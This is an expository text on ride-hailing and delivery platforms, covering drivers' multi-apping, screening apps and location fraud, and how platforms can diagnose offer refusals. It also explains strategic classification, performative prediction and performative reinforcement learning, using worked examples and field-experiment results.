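In *Competing Platforms and Transport Equilibrium*, Rosaia (2024) estimated from outside the companies how often drivers run two ride-hailing apps at once. When a rider opens an app, the company's server sends the phone the positions of nearby free cars. Rosaia requested these positions every few seconds from a dense grid of points across New York, from mid-May to mid-July 2019, and collected about 37 million tracks of idle cars on two platforms. A car whose driver is running both apps should appear on both at the same time and place, so Rosaia counted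 two tracks as the same car if at least 90 percent of the shorter one overlapped with the other.

This test matched 4.5 percent of drivers. Some matches were probably different cars that happened to be close together, because the same test matched 1.7 percent of tracks within a single platform, where each track belonged to a different driver. The real share of drivers who ran both apps may therefore be nearer 3 percent. A rougher estimate, based on how often drivers changed platform, is 13 percent. Allon and others found in 2023 that drivers did so between consecutive trips about 5 percent of the time. The two companies handled 75 and 25 percent of trips, so drivers who always ran both apps would change about 37.5 percent of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), and 5 divided by 37.5 is about 13 percent.

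Even 13 percent is low, but half of all drivers completed trips for both companies in July 2019. Most of them apparently worked on one app for a while and then switched to the other. The average wait between trips was only about ten minutes, so running a second app couldn't save much time. Drivers ran both apps more often when waits were longer, so the figure could be much higher in a city with less demand.

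Running both apps was also awkward because many apps sent requests only when open on the main screen. Drivers needed a second phone or extra software such as Mystro, which cost $5 a week. Drivers who declined too many requests could lose a higher status and its benefits. Some Uber drivers still carry a second phone to avoid switching between apps, according to Greenbaum's *The Reason Why Uber Drivers Use Two Phones* (2026).

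Platforms have reasons to discourage this, but it can reduce wasted driving. In Rosaia's simulation, making every idle driver available to both companies cut traffic by 7.5 percent and raised riders' benefits and the platforms' profits.

Workers can also move between services run by the same company. Platform Papers' *The Hidden Cost of Platform Diversification* describes a fall in ride-hailing trips after Uber Eats launched in New York, as drivers spent some of their time delivering food. Delivery paid less on average, $12.21 an hour against $14.25 for driving, but workers switched between the two to fill slow periods. In the ride-hailing records alone, this would look like drivers taking time off.

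### Apps that screen offers

Some drivers use software to help them judge offers in the few seconds available. GigU, a Brazilian company formerly called StopClub, has expanded to the United States. Its promotional page, *Driving the Gig Economy's Dignity Revolution*, lists spoken alerts, automatic screenshots and a history of which offers paid best.

GigU's *They don't want you to choose better. We do* claims that drivers' average profits rise by "up to 30%" with tools like this. GigU sells the product, and it's unclear what "up to" an average means. Even if some drivers gain that much, they may do so by leaving poor trips to others. If every driver in a city used the same tool, those trips would go unserved or have to pay more.

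Screening apps can make acceptance jump at a particular pay rate. Suppose many drivers set their apps to recommend trips that pay at least $1.50 a mile. Acceptance might be 20 percent at $1.45 and 80 percent at $1.55. A model in which acceptance rises smoothly with pay could predict about 50 percent at both rates. The platform would then underestimate how many refusals it could avoid by adding ten cents a mile.

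Platforms can remove drivers who decline too often. WageIndicator's *Judge rejects driver's claim against Uber* (2024) reports a São Paulo court ruling that Uber need not keep a driver who breaks its rules by refusing too many rides. The following year, after a complaint by GigU, Brazil's competition authority ordered Uber to disclose how many drivers it had banned since 2020 and why, according to WageIndicator's *Uber Ordered to Provide Data on Operations and Driver Bans Since 2020* (2025). Bans also distort the data, because removing the pickiest drivers raises the acceptance rate even when the offers are no better.

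### False locations and fake orders

A worker who reports a false location can get offers from a busy area without driving there. Some couriers did this by hanging phones in trees near Whole Foods, and software can do it by giving the delivery app invented coordinates. Possible signs include a car that seems to move impossibly fast, many accounts at exactly the same spot, and couriers who seem to be next door but take 15 minutes to arrive. Tall buildings can also make a phone's location jump, so one strange reading is weak evidence of faking.

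With a fake order, the worker gets paid for a delivery that never happens. The same customer and courier accounts may repeatedly appear together, and the restaurant may have no record of the food. The DoorDash fraud shows how costly one scheme can be. However, prosecutions are a poor measure of how common fraud is, because they include only people who got caught.

False records also distort what the dispatcher learns. If a driver pretends to wait downtown and accepts a trip, the system credits the fare to the downtown zone. Repeated fake orders can likewise make a restaurant's neighbourhood look busier than it is. The platform therefore has to remove these records from its training data as well as stop the payments.

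### Finding the reason for a refusal

A driver who cares only about money will accept a job when:

fare + value of destination − cost of the job ≥ value of continuing to wait

The platform knows the fare and has estimates of the two values, but it doesn't know the driver's costs, such as fuel, back pain or a fear of driving in a certain district. Nor does it know whether a better offer has just appeared on another app, which raises the value of waiting. A low fare, a high cost and a good alternative can all lead to the same refusal. A worker may also refuse a job in order to gain from the platform's rule.

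It can be hard to tell why a worker refuses an order. Tech Times UK's *Migrant Delivery Workers in France Use Multiple Phones to Push Uber Eats* (2026) reports a viral allegation that couriers reject low-paying orders on several phones until the pay reaches €15 or more. The claim is unverified, and Uber's documentation doesn't confirm that refusals raise the pay. If they did, some couriers might refuse because they expected an increase, while others might think the first offer was too low. The two groups would differ in whether they would accept the first offer if they knew it was final.

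The following checks can help separate the explanations.

| Check | The job pays too little | The worker has a hidden cost or another offer | The worker is exploiting a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add pay to randomly chosen offers | Many more workers accept | Some workers still refuse | Acceptance depends on whether the exploit still pays more |
| Compare workers who receive similar offers | Most refuse | Refusals vary by worker or moment | Refusals are concentrated where the rule rewards them |
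| Look at what happens next | The worker waits for a better-paid job | The worker goes home or drives a route that looks like another job | The worker repeats the steps that trigger the reward |
| Remove the suspected reward for some workers | Little changes | Little changes | The behaviour becomes less common |

Varying pay at random helps separate its effect on acceptance from the effect of timing. In ordinary records, well-paid jobs often come at busy times, when workers also have better alternatives. If a platform randomly adds nothing, $2 or $4 to the pay for similar trips, and acceptance is 40, 55 and 70 percent respectively, the original pay was too low for many of the workers who refused. If acceptance barely changes, the platform should look for another reason for the refusals, such as a dangerous pickup point.

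No single check is enough, because extra pay can also persuade someone to put up with a hidden problem. A $4 increase might persuade a driver to enter a district that still feels unsafe. Comparing drivers can help, because if one driver refuses trips to a district that others readily accept, raising pay for everyone is an expensive solution.

A platform can test whether workers are exploiting a rule by changing the rule for some orders while keeping the pay the same. In the French case, it could take a random sample of orders, tell couriers that the first price for these was final, and not raise it. If couriers then accepted more of those orders at the same price, many of the earlier refusals were probably attempts to get an increase. In the case of the phones in trees, Amazon could have chosen at random among all couriers within a mile for some orders, so that a phone by the door gave no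 advantage.

The platform can also ask workers why they refused, as long as their answers don't affect future offers. Workers may not believe this. When Tu and colleagues surveyed drivers, the drivers most often asked what the study was for and whether the interviewers worked for Uber or Lyft. So an independent researcher may get franker answers than the platform would.

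## Writing the workers' response into the objective

Once a platform has some idea of how workers respond to a rule, it can account for that response before deploying the next rule. To do this, it has to estimate what workers would do under a policy that nobody has tried, and judge the policy by that estimate. DiDi's and Lyft's dispatchers instead treat acceptance rates as fixed.

### Buying books to get into school

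*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school could use the number of books to predict which applicants will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can buy many of them and leave them unread.

The paper treats this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their features, such as the number of books they own. Contestant sees the rule and can change those features at a cost, which Jury also knows. Contestant makes the change if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Jury wants its decision to match what Contestant deserved before changing anything. Since Jury can predict how Contestant will respond, it should choose the rule that works best after that response.

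Suppose children from homes with at least 50 books do well, and every family would buy up to 40 more books to get a place. If the school sets its cut-off at 50, any family with at least ten books can buy enough to qualify. If it sets the cut-off at 90, only families that already had at least 50 will reach it, and the school admits exactly the children it wants. However, a family with 50 books has to buy 40 more that nobody will read.

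Hardt and colleagues show that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure like this one. For costs in general the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it can be hard even to find a rule that no single small change would improve. These hardness results concern the worst cases, and a platform setting one or two numbers can try all the values.

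Jury doesn't need to know the costs exactly either. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a rough estimate of what spammers would lose by changing their messages. The method did better than a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged the amount.

The Amazon couriers who hung phones in trees were in Contestant's position, and their cost was a spare phone. The game assumes that changing a feature never affects what Jury is trying to judge. That holds for phones in trees and unread books, but not for a courier who actually parks next to the shop and so collects orders sooner.

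### The response map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) allows for both kinds of change. In one of its examples, a bank predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely even though the borrower hasn't tried to fool anyone. Strategic classification is a special case of the paper's framework.

The symbol θ (theta) stands for the policy's settings, which could be a single pay rate or every number in a value function. The response map, D(θ), gives the data that will appear after the platform deploys θ and people respond to it. For a dispatcher, these data include which offers workers accept, where they wait and when they go home. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly policy θ does on a single record z. If the platform wants to maximize profit, the loss is profit with the sign reversed.

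The performative risk is the average loss on the data that the policy itself brings about:

PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

E is the average over records drawn from D(θ). The policy appears twice because it affects both the decisions and the data. Ordinary training varies the decisions but keeps the data fixed.

A policy is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk:

θ_PO = arg min_θ E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

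where "arg min" means the θ that gives the lowest value. A policy is performatively stable if nothing else would do better on the data it has produced:

θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{z ~ D(θ_PS)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

To find the optimal policy, the platform has to judge each candidate policy on the data that candidate would produce. It can test whether its current policy is stable by judging every candidate on that policy's data. If the current policy comes out best, retraining will leave it unchanged.

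### Paying more for declined orders

Suppose a completed delivery is worth $10 to a platform before it pays the courier. The platform first offers each order at $5. If the courier declines, the platform offers the order once more at 5 + s dollars, where s is a raise it chooses between $0 and $2. Couriers accept this second offer with probability 0.5 + 0.25s. If they decline again, the order lapses and the platform earns nothing from it.

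At the moment there is no raise, and couriers accept 80 percent of first offers. If a is the share of first offers they accept, the average profit per order is:

profit = 5a + (1 − a)(0.5 + 0.25s)(5 − s)

The 5a comes from orders that couriers take at the first offer, and the rest comes from second offers.

An analyst with only the old data will keep a at 0.8. With no raise, profit is 4.00 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 5 = $4.50. With a raise of $1.50, couriers accept 87.5 percent of second offers and the platform keeps $3.50 on each, so the predicted profit is 4.00 + 0.2 × 0.875 × 3.50 = $4.61. No other raise gives a higher predicted profit on these data, so the platform introduces it.

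Couriers then learn that declining an order can lead to a better offer. Suppose each dollar of the raise lowers acceptance of first offers by 20 percentage points, so that a = 0.8 − 0.2s. With the $1.50 raise, couriers accept half of first offers, and profit falls to 2.50 + 0.5 × 0.875 × 3.50 = $4.03.

| | No raise | $1.50 raise, predicted from old data | $1.50 raise, after couriers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
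| First offers accepted | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Orders completed | 90% | 97.5% | 93.75% |
| Courier pay per order | $4.50 | $5.14 | $5.34 |
| Platform profit per order | $4.50 | $4.61 | $4.03 |

Retraining won't reveal the mistake. The new data show couriers accepting half of first offers, so the analyst now sets a to 0.5. The model predicts a profit of $4.03 an order with the raise, which is what the platform now earns, and $3.75 without it. The raise now appears to be worth 28 cents an order, up from 11 cents before the launch, so the platform keeps it and the policy is stable. The same thing would happen with any value of a below 1, because the best raise always maximizes (0.5 + 0.25s)(5 − s), which peaks at s = $1.50.

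To find the optimum, the platform has to let a change with s. Putting 0.8 − 0.2s in place of a gives:

profit = 4.5 − 0.35s + 0.1s² − 0.05s³

This keeps falling as s rises from 0 to 2, so the optimal policy is to offer no raise. That policy isn't stable, though, because optimizing on data from couriers who have never seen a raise gives a raise of $1.50. The example does have a stable policy, but it isn't optimal.

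Retraining settles at $1.50 because a slightly larger raise would barely change the profit from second offers. But a larger raise would also lead more couriers to decline first offers. Each time one does, the platform gives up $5 for an expected $3.06 from the second offer, a loss of $1.94. Retraining leaves out this loss because it treats the number of declined first offers as fixed.

"Optimal" here means best for the platform's profit. The raise costs the platform 47 cents an order, but couriers earn 84 cents more and customers get more of their orders delivered. But half of all orders now go to a second offer, up from a fifth, so many customers wait longer. A platform that aimed only to complete orders would choose the full $2 raise, because couriers would then deliver every order. The figures are made up, but real couriers have organized to decline low offers, hoping for better ones.

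### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the distance between stable and optimal policies is at most 2Lε/γ. Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the policy, L measures how strongly the loss depends on the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its lowest point. A stable policy is therefore a good substitute for the optimal one when workers barely react.

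But the limit can be too loose to be useful, and a stable policy can be the worst one available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves this with a simple construction. In one version, the policy is a single number θ between −1 and 1, the data are a single number z, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z. Suppose people respond to the policy by setting z to 0.75θ. Each round of retraining then multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks towards zero, the only stable policy. Substituting the response into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so retraining converges to the worst possible policy.

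A platform can check whether its policy is stable using only the data the policy has produced. Checking whether the policy is optimal is much harder, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. The platform would need to know how well every alternative would do after people had responded to it.

Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no study that has collected a response map from the real world. To collect one, someone would have to deploy each policy and wait for people to adapt, which could take years for bank loans. The map would cover only the policies they had tried, and a dispatcher with a separate value for every part of a city has far too many settings to test one by one.

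Workers don't see those settings either. They respond to what they notice, such as how often a declined order comes back with better pay, so a useful response map may need only a few inputs.

### Modelling the response

Miller and colleagues propose first estimating the response map from a limited number of trials, then choosing the policy that does best under that estimate. In the delivery example, the platform could offer no raise in some cities and a $1 raise in others, then wait for couriers to learn. It would find that couriers accept 80 percent of first offers with no raise and 60 percent with the $1 raise. A straight line through these two points gives the correct response map, and the platform would rightly choose no raise.

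However, the answer depends on that straight line. Suppose couriers ignore any raise of up to 50 cents, and acceptance falls only after that. Both trials would give the same results as before, but a 50-cent raise would earn $4.56 an order, more than no raise would. The platform needs either more trials or a good reason to expect acceptance to follow a particular shape.

Economists usually derive the shape of the response by assuming that everyone gives a perfect best response. Suppose every courier's costs come to $4 an order, and a courier who declines has an even chance of getting the second offer. Accepting the first offer earns $1 after costs, while declining it earns 0.5 × (1 + s) on average, where s is the raise in dollars. Declining is better when the raise is more than $1, so under this model couriers accept every first offer when the raise is 99 cents and decline every one when it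 is $1.01.

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) criticizes the assumption partly because it produces sudden jumps like this, which are rare in practice. Couriers have different costs and misjudge their chances, and some never notice that the rule has changed, so acceptance is more likely to fall gradually.

They also show that a stable policy may no longer exist if even a few people don't respond strategically. In the school example, suppose a few families never hear about the cut-off of 90 books. Those with 50 to 89 books don't buy more, and the school rejects them. If it later learns that their children did well elsewhere, retraining will lower the cut-off to 50, and families with only ten books will start buying again. The school will then have a reason to raise the cut-off, so no cut-off will last through repeated retraining.

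Jagadeesan and colleagues also object that assuming perfect gaming harms the people the rule is supposed to reward. A school that expects every family to game the rule perfectly will set a very high cut-off, and deserving families then have to buy a lot of useless books. They prove that, across a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, assuming perfect best response leads to the rule that imposes the greatest burden of this kind. Similarly, a platform that assumed every driver would do anything to reach a higher status would demand a very high acceptance rate, and honest drivers would have to take many bad trips to meet it.

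Noisy response, an alternative to perfect best response, assumes that people aim for the best response but miss it by a random amount. The total response then changes smoothly as the rule changes. For the same limit on what people will spend on gaming, the cut-offs are less strict than under perfect best response. A platform would have to estimate the size of the typical miss as well as the cost of changing behaviour, and both require information about individual workers.

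Some people don't calculate at all. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a model of loan applications in which rejected applicants copy some features of other people chosen at random. That model may better describe a new driver who follows tips from a forum.

None of these models includes time. In the basic framework, a policy always produces the same data, regardless of how long it has been running or what came before it. A more elaborate version lets the new data depend on both the policy and the old data. A platform needs something like this if couriers take months to learn about a raise or keep declining first offers for a while after the raise ends.

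### Measuring the response in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, report a field experiment in Nairobi that put these ideas into practice. Many people in Kenya borrow through apps that base lending decisions on how applicants use their phones, so borrowers can try to improve their chances by using their phones differently. The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that monitored phone use in a similar way and paid people according to what it inferred about them. The experiment had 1,557 participants.

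The researchers first recorded how participants used their phones when nothing depended on it, then paid them to change one behaviour at a time. For example, a participant might receive 12 Kenyan shillings, or about 12 US cents, for each incoming call that week. The researchers chose the behaviour and the amount at random so they could estimate how hard each behaviour was to change.

Their model assumes that each further change costs a person more than the last, in a way that makes the total response proportional to the reward:

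new behaviour = natural behaviour + reward ÷ cost

The cost of making calls came out at 0.48, so a reward of 0.625 cents a call would lead to about 1.3 extra calls a week. The cost of sending texts was only 0.035, so a penalty of 0.395 cents a text would lead people to send about 11 fewer. Behaviour that depended on other people was harder to change, and the average length of calls hardly changed.

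With these estimates, the researchers could choose a rule that would predict well after people had responded to it. The standard rule for spotting high earners raised a person's score for making calls and receiving texts, and lowered it for sending texts. The adjusted rule relied mostly on calls. It reduced the penalty for sending texts by almost three quarters and replaced received texts with evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

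In the final phase, participants saw offers of money, such as up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high earners. The researchers assigned the standard or the adjusted rule at random, and told some participants exactly how the rule worked. The table gives the typical error in payments, averaged over several target characteristics.

| | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
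| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23 percent. The disclosed adjusted rule had an error only 9.3 percent larger than that of the secret standard rule. Across all targets combined, the difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance. For income alone, the difference was 19 cents, which could easily be due to chance.

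The adjusted rule was slightly less accurate on the original data, where nobody had a reason to game it, so a platform that chose between the two rules using past records would have picked the wrong one. In a simulation by the same researchers, the standard rule's squared error rose from 0.25 on its training data to about 4,200 once people responded, while the adjusted rule's error went from 7.27 to 6.86.

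The experiment also supports the criticism of perfect best response. The most adaptable tenth of participants found it at least twice as easy to change their behaviour as the least adaptable tenth, mostly for reasons the researchers couldn't observe. When the researchers left these unexplained differences in people's ability to game a rule out of the model, its predictions of how the disclosed rules would perform were no better than if it had assumed that nobody would change.

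The model was good at predicting which rules would work better, but sometimes badly wrong about how well they would work. It predicted an error of $4.02 for the disclosed adjusted rule, close to the actual $4.13. For the disclosed standard rule it predicted $7.78, but the actual error was $4.64, so people gamed that rule much less effectively than expected. A platform could use such a model to choose between policies, but shouldn't rely on it to forecast profit.

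Another option is to ignore any behaviour that people can easily change. In simulations this sometimes made predictions worse, because it discarded useful information. A dispatcher would have the same problem with phone locations, which are easy to fake but too useful to ignore. It makes more sense to give them less weight where workers can easily fake them and are likely to do so.

Cheaper ways of estimating the costs had mixed results. The researchers asked 171 people to guess how Kenyans would respond to the rewards, and the correlation between the guesses and the measured costs was only 0.30. In an online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) re-estimated the costs using each person's response from only one week. Averaged over many random draws, the results were almost identical to the originals. This is encouraging for platforms because many new workers leave within months,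 but any single draw would be less reliable.

A platform could run a similar experiment by paying randomly chosen couriers small amounts to wait in certain places or accept certain jobs. But in the original experiment, phone use explained only about 3 percent of the variation in participants' incomes, and participants could earn at most about $10 a week. People who depend on an app for their living have much more reason to study its rules, and they have months to do it.

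One participant's extra calls also had no effect on what the others earned, whereas drivers share a limited number of trips. In the two-zone city, a driver who moved to the centre alone would earn almost $39 an hour, but only $30 if nine others moved too. A test on a few drivers would measure their response to the $39, but the platform would use the result to predict what happens when everyone responds at once.

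## Retraining while workers are learning too

A platform can't run an experiment like the one in Nairobi before every policy change. More often it deploys the policy, collects new records and retrains. The policy and the workers' behavior don't always stabilize under this process, although the platform assumes they eventually will.

### A forecast that drivers act on

Suppose a platform posts a forecast, f, of hourly earnings in a zone. A higher forecast attracts more drivers, who share the zone's trips, so actual earnings are 60 − kf dollars an hour, where k measures how strongly drivers react. Each week, the platform replaces the forecast with what drivers actually earned.

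| Week | k = 0.5 | k = 1.2 | k = 1.2, moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $60.00 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| 1 | $30.00 | $24.00 | $27.00 |
| 2 | $45.00 | $31.20 | $27.30 |
| 3 | $37.50 | $22.56 | $27.27 |
| 4 | $41.25 | $32.93 | $27.27 |

With k = 0.5, the forecast settles at $40, where it comes true. Each week it lands on the opposite side of $40, half as far away as the week before. With k = 1.2, a forecast of about $27.27 would also come true, but the swings around it grow by 20 percent each week. In the last column, the platform moves the forecast only halfway to each new figure. This removes 90 percent of the remaining gap each week, so the forecast settles almost immediately.

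*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example, in which a forecast of a fast trip draws drivers onto the route and makes the trip slower.

### When retraining converges

Let θ again stand for the policy's settings, and let G(θ) be the policy that the platform gets by retraining on the data θ produced. Perdomo and colleagues prove that for any two policies,

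‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

As before, ε is the sensitivity of the data to the policy, and γ is the curvature (strong convexity) of the loss, not the discount factor, which uses the same letter. β is the smoothness of the loss. If ε is below γ/β, the factor εβ/γ is below 1, so each retraining brings the policy closer to a single stable policy, wherever it started. The natural loss for the forecast is the squared error, for which β and γ are equal. The sensitivity is k, so the theorem guarantees convergence when k is below 1.

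The forecast can still converge slowly. Starting from $60, it gets within 50 cents of its final value after six retrainings if k is 0.5, but only after 39 if k is 0.9, which takes nine months at one retraining a week.

For a dispatcher, low sensitivity means that a slightly higher forecast must not attract many more drivers. Suppose drivers rush to a zone whenever its forecast is at least $30, which cuts earnings there to $20. Below $30, most stay away and the few who go earn $40. If each new forecast is set to the last observed earnings, it will alternate between $40 and $20 forever, because no forecast matches the earnings it produces. Moving the forecast only halfway toward the latest earnings each time shrinks the swing to about $7 but doesn't end it. Drivers could respond this abruptly if their screening apps used the same cut-off.

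Without strong convexity, a tiny change in the data can greatly change the best policy. For example, a platform might give its whole bonus budget to whichever of two similar zones had fewer drivers last week. Even if only a few drivers follow the bonus, they may reverse which zone has fewer, and the budget will switch zones every week. Perdomo and colleagues use a linear loss to show that this kind of switching can happen however weak the response is.

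Smoothness means that a small change in the data or the policy changes the slope of the loss only slightly. A dispatcher's objective would not be smooth if a heavy penalty began at a wait of exactly ten minutes. When waits rose from just under ten minutes to just over, the penalty would suddenly dominate the objective, and retraining could change the policy too much.

For each of the three conditions, Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never settles because that condition fails. Retraining can still converge in some of these cases, as it did in their simulation of credit scoring, which used the records of 18,357 real people and invented responses. There, retraining in small steps converged when the response was weak, even though sensitivity was above the theoretical limit for that method in every run. When the sample of records is limited, they guarantee only that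 the policy gets close to the stable one, and only if ε is below half the usual threshold.

Smaller steps also don't work for every strong reaction. They worked for the forecast because drivers' reactions pushed earnings in the opposite direction from the forecast. But more drivers in a zone can also mean shorter waits, more riders and higher earnings. Suppose actual earnings are 10 + 1.2f, where f is the forecast. Starting from $20, full retraining raises the forecast to $34 and then $50.80. Moving halfway each time raises it more slowly, to $27 and then $34.70, but it will still keep rising until the zone runs out of riders. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that small enough steps always converge when ε is below γ/β, and that no choice of step size can guarantee convergence above that threshold.

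### Policies that change where drivers go

Unlike a forecast, a dispatch policy moves drivers around and so affects the situations it will face later. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) allows both the rewards and the movement between states to depend on the deployed policy. It proves that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if both change gradually with the policy and the objective includes a large enough penalty for concentrating activity in a few states. Without the penalty, the policy could flip back and forth like the bonus budget, because total reward is linear in the time spent in each state.

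The required penalty can be very large. With 100 states, a discount factor of 0.9 and sensitivities of 0.001, the theorem requires a penalty weight of about 60 million, while the total discounted reward can't exceed 10 if each step earns at most 1. A dispatcher trained this way would spread drivers as evenly as possible and almost ignore earnings. However, the theorem covers the worst case. In the researchers' tests, on a small grid where one agent steered and others could overrule it, a weight of 1 was enough when the other agents responded smoothly, but not when they responded abruptly.

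*Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends the proof to problems with many states that a smaller set of features can describe. Such problems are closer to a real city. When the platform learns from a sample of trips, both proofs also assume that the records cover enough of what a better policy would do. For example, a dispatcher that never sends anyone to a suburb can't learn from its own records what drivers would earn there.

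Both papers assume the environment responds at once. Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the environment depend on its previous state as well as on the new policy. They assume the influence of the past fades, so conditions settle if the platform keeps the same policy. They compare retraining every round with waiting several rounds between retrainings, and propose a third method that also waits but reuses records from the earlier rounds. In theory, the third method needs the fewest new records per round when the past has a strong influence. It also converged fastest in their simulation.

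All these methods aim for a stable policy, which can be a poor one, like the $1.50 raise for declined orders. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) presents the first method proven to reach the performatively optimal policy in a reasonable amount of computation. The method tries slightly different policies, compares the results after the environment has responded, and moves in the better direction. A platform could do the same with raises of $1.40 and $1.60. Once couriers had learned about the raises, the platform would earn $4.07 an order at $1.40 and $3.99 at $1.60, so it would lower the raise.

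Chen and Huang assume that the environment responds smoothly, with no sudden change even in the rate of response, and that every state keeps getting enough visits. They also add a reward for choosing actions at random, which must be strong enough to outweigh the environment's response. The policy is optimal for an objective that includes this reward, so it may not bring the highest earnings. For each comparison, a platform would also have to deploy policies and wait for workers to adapt. Chen and Huang tested the method in a five-state simulation, where ordinary retraining stayed at its starting policy.

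*Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops the assumption that responses are gradual. Without it, there may be no single stable policy, as with the drivers who rush in at $30, but a random mixture of policies can still be stable. If the platform posts forecasts just above and just below $30 equally often, drivers earn $20 half the time and $40 the other half. They average $30, so no other single forecast would fit those data better. Farina and Perdomo proved in 2026 that a stable mixture always exists for predictions like this, however abruptly people respond.

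Mandal shows that this doesn't carry over fully to reinforcement learning. In one of the paper's examples, a policy chooses between two actions at each of a series of stages. The environment adapts to the deployed policy, so that at each stage the action the policy uses less often is safe and the other fails 20 percent of the time. With ten stages, a mixture of policies that each lean very slightly toward one action or the other gets through all of them about 35 percent of the time. Changing the choice at one stage doesn't help, because each action is safe half the time. But a policy that always chose the same action would face no risk in half the cases, and would succeed about 55 percent of the time on average. The mixture is therefore locally stable, because no small change improves it, but not globally stable.

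Retraining with Mandal's method reaches local stability without any assumption about how the environment responds. The remaining gap shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. For global stability, Mandal assumes that the chances of moving between states stay within a fixed distance of some reference pattern, though they can change arbitrarily within that range. Even then, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a range of 0.01, the guarantee allows a gap of up to 9 when the total reward can't exceed 10, so it rules out very little. Mandal also proves that some gap is unavoidable when the number of sampled trips is limited, but the proven minimum is only about 0.01 in this case.

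Mandal also assumes that the environment responds to whichever policy the platform has drawn from the mixture. Drivers who can't tell which policy is running will respond to the mixture as a whole, a case the paper doesn't cover. Mandal's paper contains no experiments. Mandal and colleagues, Rank and colleagues, and Chen and Huang all tested their methods in small simulations, not on platform data.

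### Who moves first

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order in which two sides move depends on how quickly each updates. By that argument, a platform that chooses a policy does not necessarily move first, even though workers respond to it. In one of their examples, a spam filter retrains every couple of hours while spammers change their emails once a week. By the time the spammers count the week's clicks, the filter has already adapted to the new emails. The spammers do best with emails that will still work after the filter has adapted, so in effect they move first. If the filter stayed the same for months, it would move first.

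Both the platform and its workers can do better when workers move first and the platform responds. Suppose the platform scores workers on a feature that deserves a weight of 1, and workers can inflate the feature by up to 2 units. If the platform commits to a rule first, workers inflate the feature by the full 2 units. The platform does best by cutting the weight to 0.2, so workers gain 0.4 points. If workers move first, they have to allow for the platform lowering the weight as they inflate the feature more, so they do best by inflating it by only 1 unit. The platform then sets the weight to 0.5, and workers gain 0.5 points. The platform's loss from gaming also falls, from 0.4 to 0.25.

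DiDi updates its zone values every ten seconds, while Uber's drivers in Chicago were still improving after thousands of trips. In the short run, drivers' habits stay fixed and the zone values adapt to them. If drivers gradually abandon a district, its value changes long before they reconsider, so they learn from earnings that already reflect the dispatcher's response. Other parts of a dispatcher, such as the weights in the score or the rules for bonuses, may stay the same for months. Drivers have time to learn those, so the platform still moves first when it sets them.

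Zrnic and colleagues treat workers as one group with a common aim, but a single driver among thousands barely affects a zone's value and has no reason to think about how the dispatcher will react. Drivers could take advantage of moving first if they acted as a group, for example by logging off together to trigger surge pay. A single driver could also gain this advantage if the dispatcher learned from that driver's own record, which would give the driver a reason to mislead it. Zrnic and colleagues tested their theory only in simulations and didn't measure how fast real drivers learn.

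### How often to retrain, and how far to move

A platform can update its estimates without deploying them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared deploying a new model after every record with collecting many records first. In their experiments, immediate deployment generally worked better when people responded weakly to the model, and waiting worked better when they responded strongly. Waiting also makes sense when each deployment is expensive.

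But waiting can bring back the swings if drivers adjust slowly. In the forecast example with k = 1.2, suppose actual earnings move only halfway towards 60 − 1.2f each week. Weekly retraining then produces the figures in the table's last column, because the drivers' slow adjustment has the same effect as a smaller step. If the platform instead waits for drivers to adjust fully before each retraining, the growing swings return.

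Retraining early is also risky. If a platform raises the pay for declined orders, the raise looks profitable in the first week because most couriers haven't yet learned to decline orders to get it. A sensible compromise is to wait long enough to see the full response, then move only part of the way towards the new estimate.

In the forecast example, moving a fraction a of the way multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − a(1 + k). The forecast settles if a is less than 2/(1 + k), which is about 91 percent when k is 1.2 and 50 percent when k is 3. A platform that doesn't know k should start with small steps, especially if drivers react late. When k is 2.5 and the platform moves halfway each time, the forecast settles if drivers respond to the current forecast, but the swings grow if they respond to the previous week's.

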